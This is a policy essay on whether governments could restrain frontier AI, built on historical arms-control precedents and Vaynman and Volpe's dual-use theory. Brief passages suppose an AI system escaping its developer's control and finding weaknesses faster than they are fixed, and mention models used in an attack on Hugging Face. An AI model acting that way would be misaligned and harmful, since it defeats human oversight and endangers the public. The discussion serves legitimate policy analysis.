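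Soviet leaders responded by expanding their programme. By 1974 they had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no firm evidence until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding a programme too.

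People who think AI can't be restrained can cite this history. A great power signed a treaty and broke it on an enormous scale for 17 years after it took effect, and its rivals got proof only because someone defected. If a secret AI project could overtake an honest competitor in two or three years, proof would come far too late.

Supporters of restraint can reply that the United States came to no harm. The Soviet Union never used its secret weapons against the West, and they gave it no visible advantage in the Cold War. Nixon's decision would have been sensible even if he had known the Soviet Union would cheat, because his reasons did not depend on Soviet behaviour.

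The United States could safely give up biological weapons in 1969, even if the Soviet Union kept its own, only because they added so little to a nuclear arsenal. Most people who worry about an AI race expect a lead in AI to matter much more. The precedent is also weaker if the fear is loss of control, since a secret project that went wrong could harm the countries that had kept their promise to restrict AI. American nuclear weapons could deter Soviet leaders from using smallpox, but they could not have stopped it from spreading after an accident.

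Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the sociologist James Hughes rejects the precedent for a different reason. No country gave up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine development, and none should. Hughes sees no comparable line between safe and dangerous AGI research. His objection applies to a ban on all AI research, but has less force against a ban on one use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

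### Nuclear programmes that stopped

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. Knox and Squassoni (2021) note that only nine countries have them today. The CIA made the same mistake after India's first nuclear test in 1974, when it named ten other countries with the potential and motive to build a bomb. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built one since, according to the history site Bunk, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

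*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) gives the best count. It lists 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, including 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. (One published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17.) South Africa later disarmed, so 22 of the 31 have no nuclear weapons.

These totals depend on definitions. *Country position on nuclear weapons* (Our World in Data, 2024), which uses Bleek's data, counts a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders explored whether getting them was possible and desirable. A country is "pursuing" them if it has an active programme to build weapons or to become able to build them at short notice. It possesses them if it has a device it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine do not count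 as possessors, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their territory. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) uses only two stages, a weapons programme and possession, so it leaves out countries that only considered nuclear weapons.

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas writes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had "undertaken or considered". That is correct, but many of those states had only considered one. Of the 17 that launched a programme, 10 got the bomb. Some of the other seven did not stop by choice. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Many states therefore decided against starting a programme, but rather few chose to end a serious one.

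The states that held back mostly had less need of a bomb. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state wants nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat that no ally will reliably deal with. They add that it can finish building them only if it is strong enough, or well enough protected by an ally, that its enemies don't attack first. Brazil had little reason to want a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a former navy minister, Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

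South Korea faced a military threat when it began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. American officials warned that the programme put the alliance at risk, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. It had less need for a bomb under American protection, and it was unwilling to risk losing that protection to build one. Sweden had no formal ally, but its military leaders realised that a bomb would take money from the aircraft and troops they needed more. Sweden gave up the option in 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

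Outside pressure works better on a country that has something to lose. Civilian nuclear power usually hasn't helped weapons spread, even though it gives a country the necessary skills. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* explains that a civilian programme also makes a secret military one more likely to be noticed, and makes sanctions more damaging to a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment. The same could be true of AI in countries that depend on imported chips.

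These cases are a limited guide to the United States and China. An ally can protect South Korea, but no ally is strong enough to protect the United States or China from the other. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all built nuclear weapons and kept them. China tested its first bomb in 1964, when it was very poor and had hostile relations with both superpowers. The nuclear record supports some optimism about stopping AI programmes in smaller countries, but very little about stopping them in the two leading powers.

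### A limit on missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a closer parallel, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the weapon they agreed to limit. The Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. When American officials proposed limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defensive weapons save lives.

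The United States argued that a missile shield would make both countries less safe. Each side relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one built a shield, the other would add missiles to get through it, and extra missiles cost less than extra interceptors. A country with a shield might also be tempted to strike first in a crisis, since the shield would only have to stop the few enemy missiles that survived the strike. Soviet leaders came to accept limits, partly because they feared that the United States would use its technology to win a race in defences.

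The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months, because 100 interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

Each side could check the other by satellite, since missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. Although the Soviet Union was slow to comply, the United States had found the violation in time, because one unfinished radar could not protect a country.

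Maas credits concerns about risk and treaty commitments with stopping several American schemes for defence from space. These included Excalibur, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Brilliant Pebbles, which would have put thousands of small interceptors into orbit. Treaty commitments were one of several obstacles. Excalibur never worked as its promoters had claimed, and the Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles after the Soviet Union's collapse had removed the main reason for it.

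In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He argued that it belonged to the Cold War and prevented the United States from defending itself against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Russia was too weak to do much in response. It called the withdrawal a mistake and abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway. In 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield with interceptors in space, much like the projects that had lapsed in the 1990s.

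For 30 years, two hostile powers kept a limit on something they both valued because each thought an unlimited race would leave it worse off. The same reason would apply to AI if both governments came to believe that racing endangered their own countries. The six-month notice period would be a weaker safeguard for AI. After 2002 the United States needed years to build even a small defence, which gave Russia time to adjust. A government that had stopped training AI models but kept its chips could start a new training run on the day it left the agreement.

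### When the threat returns

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. These mines go on killing civilians for decades after a war ends. In 1996, the International Committee of the Red Cross had published a study concluding that their limited military value did not justify the harm. Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty. When Finland and Poland became members in 2012, they gave up a weapon they knew Russia would keep.

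After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five countries bordering Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries cited the increased military danger, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025).

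Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country faced no immediate military threat, but he pointed to its long border with a state outside the treaty and to the way Russia was fighting in Ukraine, according to the Russian outlet RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026). He promised that Finland would not use mines in peacetime. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Finland was preparing to make a million mines.

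The war also changed opinions about whether mines are useful. The Polish politician Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska claimed that almost three million anti-personnel mines had significantly delayed the Russians at the start of the invasion (UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* (2026)). She was defending Poland's withdrawal, and the figure needs better support. Stronger evidence comes from 2023, when dense Russian minefields of anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive.

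The humanitarian case against mines has not changed, but five governments that still accepted it decided that their own defence came first. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites a count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026), Overton warns that the plan endangers civilians and weakens international protections. In its notice to the United Nations (2025), Poland insisted that its values had not changed and that it would keep supporting mine clearance and helping victims.

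The treaty's drafters had tried to prevent this. A country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, as the United Nations noted when it recorded Finland's withdrawal. The five countries left while they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the UN says is not allowed. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, objected that such treaties exist mainly to govern conduct in war, and that keeping them in peacetime but dropping them when danger comes undermines all of humanitarian law. He is right about their purpose, but a rule that blocks withdrawal only during war gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early.

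A threat makes withdrawal more likely but not certain. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Like the other five, it belongs to NATO, but its Russian border is short and in the far north, whereas Finland's runs for more than 1,300 kilometres.

In *Enough* (2003), a book mainly about genetic engineering, the environmental writer Bill McKibben gave an older and more hopeful example. He cited Japan's decision to give up firearms in the 1600s as proof that a society can reject a powerful technology. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) had popularized the story. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1603, its government restricted gun-making to a few places and ordered fewer and fewer weapons. Perrin thought that the samurai, the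 warrior class, had also come to despise a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman. Maas includes the episode in a list of cases of restraint, describing it as a 250-year firearms ban.

Historians of Japan dispute that the country banned guns. David Howell explained in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to protect crops from wild animals. Domains also kept guns in their armouries. The government controlled who could own a gun, and warriors rarely fired one in battle because there were hardly any battles for two centuries after 1638.

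Sotala and Yampolskiy object that Japan went on to fight in the Second World War. They answer McKibben's other example, China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s, by noting that China now has a navy. These replies show only that restraint doesn't last forever, and a 200-year pause would satisfy almost anyone who worries about AI. The historians' objection is more damaging because it implies that most of the restraint never happened. Even in Perrin's version, the shoguns had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious enemy abroad. When the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports, Japan began buying and making modern weapons as fast as it could.

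### How AI compares

States found it easier to give up these weapons when they had little use for them, when they had another way to deter attack, when people thought the weapons shameful, or when rivals could detect cheating. No case met all four conditions.

| Weapon | Military usefulness | Other protection | Moral stigma | Detection of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Low for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Strong | Very hard |
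| Nuclear weapons, in states that stopped | Low without a serious threat | Often an ally | Moderate | Fairly good |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Low against a large attack | Nuclear weapons | None | Good |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Low in peacetime opinion, higher after 2022 | Other weapons and, for many, NATO | Strong | Good for use, poor for stocks |

A weapon's usefulness seems to matter most in whether states give it up. The stigma against mines was as strong in 2025 as in 1997, but it did not restrain governments on Russia's border once they thought they needed mines. Missile defence carried no stigma, yet the limit on it lasted three decades. Maas adds other weapons that fit the pattern, such as Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It is hard to think of a military target that would require such a bomb.

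Armies already use AI to find objects in drone footage, to guide drones whose radio link the enemy has jammed, and to suggest targets. An American official told Bloomberg in 2024 that such software had helped choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much difference AI makes, because armies keep their results secret and manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Many of these systems are far smaller than frontier models. The software that steers a drone has to run on a chip inside the drone, so a halt to frontier training would not affect that software.

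The attack on Hugging Face showed that frontier AI has military value in cyberwarfare, but it is still only an expectation that superintelligence would let one country dominate all others. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that AGI might give its first owner an immense military advantage, and that limits on research might therefore make other countries hurry. Governments can act on such a belief whether or not it is true. But in one respect an expected weapon is easier to give up than an existing one, because no military has built war plans around it yet.

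The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither would lose them by falling behind in AI. Those weapons would still deter an invasion, so a version of Nixon's reasoning applies to AI. That reasoning would fail if AI could reliably find submarines or disable the systems that control nuclear weapons, and nobody outside the two governments can say how close that is. Nuclear weapons also would not help against a rival that grew much richer.

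Efforts to restrict AI have little stigma to build on. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. That concern about machines that kill people does not extend to the general-purpose models that hundreds of millions of people use for homework and office work. Campaigners against AI have no equivalent of the mine victims whose injuries did so much to bring about the Ottawa treaty. Maas also lists strong ownership by a single institution among the factors that have helped states show restraint alone. Nixon could end the American germ programme with one order because it belonged to his own armed forces, whereas several private companies own the leading AI models.

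Detection is difficult because a data centre's shape and position do not reveal its purpose. Satellites can see a large data centre as easily as they saw the radar near Krasnoyarsk, but the radar's design and location showed what it was for. In this respect, a data centre is more like one of Biopreparat's vaccine factories.

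## Why a technology with many uses is harder to restrict

Biopreparat could pass for a vaccine maker because vaccines and germ weapons need much of the same equipment. Allied inspectors had similar trouble telling civilian from military production in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make civilian goods as well as weapons. The Germans argued that they needed the factories to earn the money for reparations. The inspectors had orders to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery built for war, but many machines were suited to both uses. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery while claiming to do railway work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) recounts the episode in an appendix to its study of why states manage to limit some weapons and not others.

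### Four effects of breadth

A ban on a technology with many uses costs more, because people lose the harmless uses along with the dangerous one. Suppose a technology earns $100 billion a year from harmless uses and $1 billion from a dangerous one. Banning only the dangerous use would cost $1 billion a year, but if the law can't separate it from the others, the ban would cost $101 billion a year for the same gain in safety.

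A technology with many uses also gives more people a reason to oppose restrictions, though their number alone doesn't decide the outcome. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. By his reasoning, the few companies that sell chatbots matter more than the hundreds of millions of people who use them. Some of those companies' owners have organised through Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But a widely used technology also affects more people who may want it restricted. Illustrators, parents and people who live beside data centres have all campaigned against AI,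 for largely unrelated reasons.

A third difficulty is defining what the ban covers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that there are many competing definitions of AI. It uses a broad one that includes any technique that lets computers and robots solve complex problems that previously only humans could solve by thinking. That definition may be adequate for a yearbook, but a law that used it would cover translation software and chess programs.

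Even a clear rule may be impossible to check. A treaty could explicitly forbid armies to let software choose human targets, and outsiders would still struggle to find out whether an army obeyed it. Better drafting can define what is forbidden, but outsiders need evidence to tell forbidden work from permitted work, and a government may have good reasons not to let anyone collect it.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

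Vaynman and Volpe built their theory around this last problem. They describe each technology on two dimensions. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Distinguishability depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions share a production process, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other.

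Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in military organisations and the civilian economy. A technology scores high if it has many different uses and additional units are cheap, as with drones. Nuclear technology scores low because it is expensive, has a few important uses and is usually separate from everything else.

Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), and a close look reveals more when the technology is used throughout the military and the economy (high integration). An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the army, but one checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones might learn about weaknesses in the country's other military drones, how many it could build in a war, and which buildings to bomb to stop production. He might also learn trade secrets.

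Combining the two dimensions gives four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, since inspectors need little access and would learn few other secrets (long-range missiles after 1970) | Possible, mostly by watching from outside or with restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with close inspection, which states can tolerate (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone", where a check that worked would reveal too much (anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, drones) |

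To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe assembled 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They counted some more than once because the technology changed over time, for a total of 29 cases: two in the easiest category, five in the dead zone, six that were hard to tell apart but had few uses, and 16 that were easy to tell apart and had many. They checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

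Long-range missiles are the best evidence that it matters whether a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart, because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

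Space technology became harder to restrict as it gained more uses. Early satellites did one job each, and American intelligence was confident that it could spot an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that the information inspectors would gather might create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

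States sometimes accept close inspection, as they have with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on inspectors going inside. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal its nuclear know-how, but it did not worry about secrets outside the nuclear industry. West German officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that their country was not building a bomb.

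### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Any difference between military and civilian AI is likely to lie deep in the code, and armies and companies will build AI into so many other systems that they will refuse to show that code to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe expect this to block agreement even after governments better understand what AI can do.

Later work supports part of this. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, so the same frontier models may end up in offices and command posts. They also describe how inspectors in the 1980s distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a treaty banned, by detecting the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no such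 measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that experts would generally accept.

The prediction for AI is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies and Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and computers. The dead zone also contains only five cases. One is motor vehicles, which hardly anyone wanted to limit, and another is modern biotechnology, where states did agree a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance. That is reasonable, but the United States signed it anyway, so the theory is better at explaining when states can verify an agreement than when they will make one.

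A treaty could also avoid the problem of telling military from civilian work by forbidding both. If it stopped everyone from training models above a certain size, inspectors would only need to find large training runs, without determining what the models were for. But civilians would lose those models too. A wider ban is therefore easier to check, but countries give up more by keeping it. Some difficulty would also remain, because a company could run permitted and forbidden jobs on the same chips. An analysis of AI verification in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, identifies shared facilities of this kind as the hardest case.

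Vaynman and Volpe suggest controlling behaviour instead of capabilities, because outsiders can often see what a state does with a technology even when they can't see what it has. Péczeli (2024) similarly thinks that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies, including AI, without limiting their development. Vaynman and Volpe admit that under this approach other states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but it is no use against a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond.

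### Whether anyone has given up such a technology

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected giving up AGI as a strategy, largely on historical grounds. They wrote in 2015 that no society had permanently abandoned a general, multi-use technology similar to AGI, and that they saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change.

The first half of the claim seems to be true, since the possible exceptions are delays or replacements. The Ottoman Empire had no press printing in Turkish until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg, which older histories attribute to a ban by the sultans. The historian Kathryn Schwartz questioned in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) whether there was such a ban, but with or without one, printing was only delayed. The European Union decided in 2023 that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, which would end most sales of new cars with combustion engines,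 though in December 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the rule. Drivers would switch to electric motors, much as refrigerator makers switched from CFCs to other chemicals.

But there have been few chances to observe such a decision. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, counts only 24 general-purpose technologies in all of history. The list starts with the domestication of plants and includes the steam engine, electricity and the internet. People had good reason to fear some of these. Boilers exploded and trains crashed, but the victims numbered in the dozens or hundreds, and engineers could learn from each accident. Almost nobody who could have stopped electricity thought it might kill everyone. Biotechnology, also on the list, comes closest to an exception. Worried scientists did stop two types of experiment,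 but only for seven months.

Vaynman and Volpe list 12 examples of technologies they excluded from their analysis, including semiconductors, railways and combustion engines. They rate ten of them as both widely used and hard to separate into military and civilian versions. No international agreement limits any of the 12. This fits their theory, but they don't count it as evidence because states never seriously considered such limits. Both sides in a rivalry could gain from building railways, for example, so they had little reason to hold back.

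The lack of a precedent is therefore weak evidence of what governments would do if they came to believe that a general-purpose technology was likely to cause a catastrophe, though it does show that restricting one would be new. The four effects of breadth are better reasons for pessimism, because they would apply equally even if there were many precedents.

### The dividing line in biology

Hughes (2007) argued in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that complete bans on nuclear, chemical or biological technology were never politically feasible, because all three have peaceful uses. Laboratories kept working on anthrax and smallpox even after governments renounced germ weapons, because developing a vaccine requires studying the disease, and natural epidemics would threaten people even if nobody made weapons.

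Hughes's objection that AGI research lacks a clear line between safe and dangerous work is fair, but the line in biology is less clear than the comparison implies. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than a fixed list of germs. The same flask of anthrax can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The Soviet Union used this ambiguity to hide its biological weapons program.

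A rule based on purpose at least addresses the danger from biological weapons, because somebody has to intend to make one. It would fail against loss of control over AI, because a company could lose control of a model it trained to cure cancer. A regulator could therefore confirm that the company meant well without knowing whether the model was safe.

Hughes favoured strong international regulation over a ban, and he expected AI to be the hardest technology to monitor because research on it would need no "facility". His argument no longer fits frontier training, which relies on large data centres. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. His point still holds for people who download a finished model, since they don't need a facility like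 that.

### How widely people use AI

Almost a billion people use AI, but businesses have been slower to adopt it. The share of American firms that reported using AI in response to the same Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large companies are further along. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

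Developers' sales have grown much faster. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, mostly in data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

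These figures measure what customers and investors spend, but the benefits are harder to find. McKinsey reports that only 37% of companies see any effect of AI on their operating profits, the same share as a year earlier. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Many firms could probably give up today's AI without much harm to their profits. Investors would lose most from a ban because they are paying for what they expect AI to become. This helps explain why a technology's owners oppose a halt so strongly even before most firms depend on it.

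### Banning particular uses

If a complete ban would sacrifice too much, a government can try to restrict only part of AI, in the spirit of Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. The EU has gone furthest with bans on particular uses. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited scoring citizens on their social behaviour, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and building databases of faces from pictures scraped from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only in a few serious cases. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

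From 2 December 2026, amendments to EU law will also prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to The National Law Review.

These bans passed because society loses very little from them, but they leave much of the danger in place. A criminal could still use a model that complies with all of them to help break into a hospital's computers, and developers are still allowed to make models more powerful. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

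In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers often can't enforce such limits by building them into the model, because harm depends on context. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They would put the defences elsewhere, for example in the filters that scan incoming email. Their objection is weaker against the ban on intimate images, because the picture itself usually shows that something is wrong.

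The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are an attempt to restrict a military use of AI. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017, and many of its members want to ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, such as those that can't tell soldiers from civilians, and require human control over the rest. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block a treaty. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly backed further work by 156 votes to 5, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against. The group's mandate ends in 2026, and a review conference that November is due to consider what comes next.

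An army that accepted a ban on drones that pick their own targets would lose something useful, since these drones keep working when the enemy jams their radios. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers it unrealistic to expect armies to abandon AI, because the Pentagon has invested so heavily in it and it has proved effective in Ukraine. The Center wants the law to limit military use instead. A rule requiring human control would still permit software that suggests a hundred targets an hour to an officer who approves them all. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. What Vaynman and Volpe call the speed of conversion is nearly instant in this case.

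### Restricting AI in one sector

Governments can also ban AI from particular kinds of work. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI psychotherapy and barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling and notes.

When a law restricts AI therapy, people who can't find or afford a human therapist may lose some help. They can still tell a general chatbot their troubles, and the law can do little about that as long as nobody markets the chatbot as a therapist. Rules for one sector work well for specialised products, such as software that reads X-rays, but less well for a general model that people can use across sectors. They are weaker still against deliberate misuse, because someone trying to make a biological weapon won't apply for a laboratory licence.

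Narayanan and Kapoor criticise laws that label a whole field, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk, because tasks within one field can differ more in risk than the fields themselves do. An insurer, for example, might use AI to refuse claims or to translate its leaflets. Regulators can fix this by naming tasks instead of fields, but they would then need a longer list and have to keep revising it.

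### Limiting only frontier training

A government could instead leave existing systems alone and stop companies from training more powerful ones. Lawmakers already use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risks, but neither prohibits training above those levels. A cap would use the same measure, so defining it would not be difficult, although checking compliance would be.

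A rule that stops some future models from being built handles AI's many uses better than the other approaches. Nobody would lose a product they already use, and the rule would directly bind only a few companies. Investors would lose money immediately, but the loss to everyone else would come later and grow each year, as people went without whatever the unbuilt models could have done for medicine or science.

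A cap on computation would leave existing models in place, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Developers could also get more from the computation it allowed. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate it would halve three times in two years, so a run at the cap would then achieve what had once taken eight times as much computation. The cap might slow this progress, since researchers test many ideas on large runs, but it would be unlikely to stop it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time it would cover more companies and more ordinary uses.

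Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the central weakness of what they call nonproliferation, meaning any policy that depends on preventing most people from obtaining powerful AI. As training gets cheaper, enforcement has to become harsher to have the same effect. Meanwhile, a few companies hold most of the power, and a single leak can defeat the policy. They would rather make society more resilient to widely available AI by fixing software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

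Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case for resilience against misuse, because better defences work against attackers with any tool. Resilience helps less against a system that its own developer can't control, if that system can find new weaknesses faster than people repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that scenario as speculative, so the disagreement about training limits stems from the disagreement about the risk.

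A cap on training has little effect on people who use AI today, but it has a much larger effect on a government that expects the next generation of models to give it an advantage over its rivals, because the government would have to give up those models.

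## How competition between great powers changes the choice

The calculations for a single decision-maker leave out what happens when one country stops developing a technology and its rival does not. The rival still builds it, and the country that stopped must then deal with a rival that has it.

### The argument from decisive power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in its strongest form in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else, including countries with nuclear weapons. AI might, for example, find an enemy's missile submarines or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. If he is right, a country that abstains lets its rival decide how to use the technology without removing the danger, and a dictatorship with that much power might last indefinitely.

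On this view, even the fear of losing control of AI is a reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build up a lead so that it could use part of it for safety work at the critical moment and negotiate a worldwide safety regime from a position of strength. A country that is level with its rival has no spare time for safety work or negotiation.

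The argument has had support in Washington for some time. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used the same reasoning against the 2025 statement on superintelligence. It pointed out that Alibaba's head had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and said that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage.

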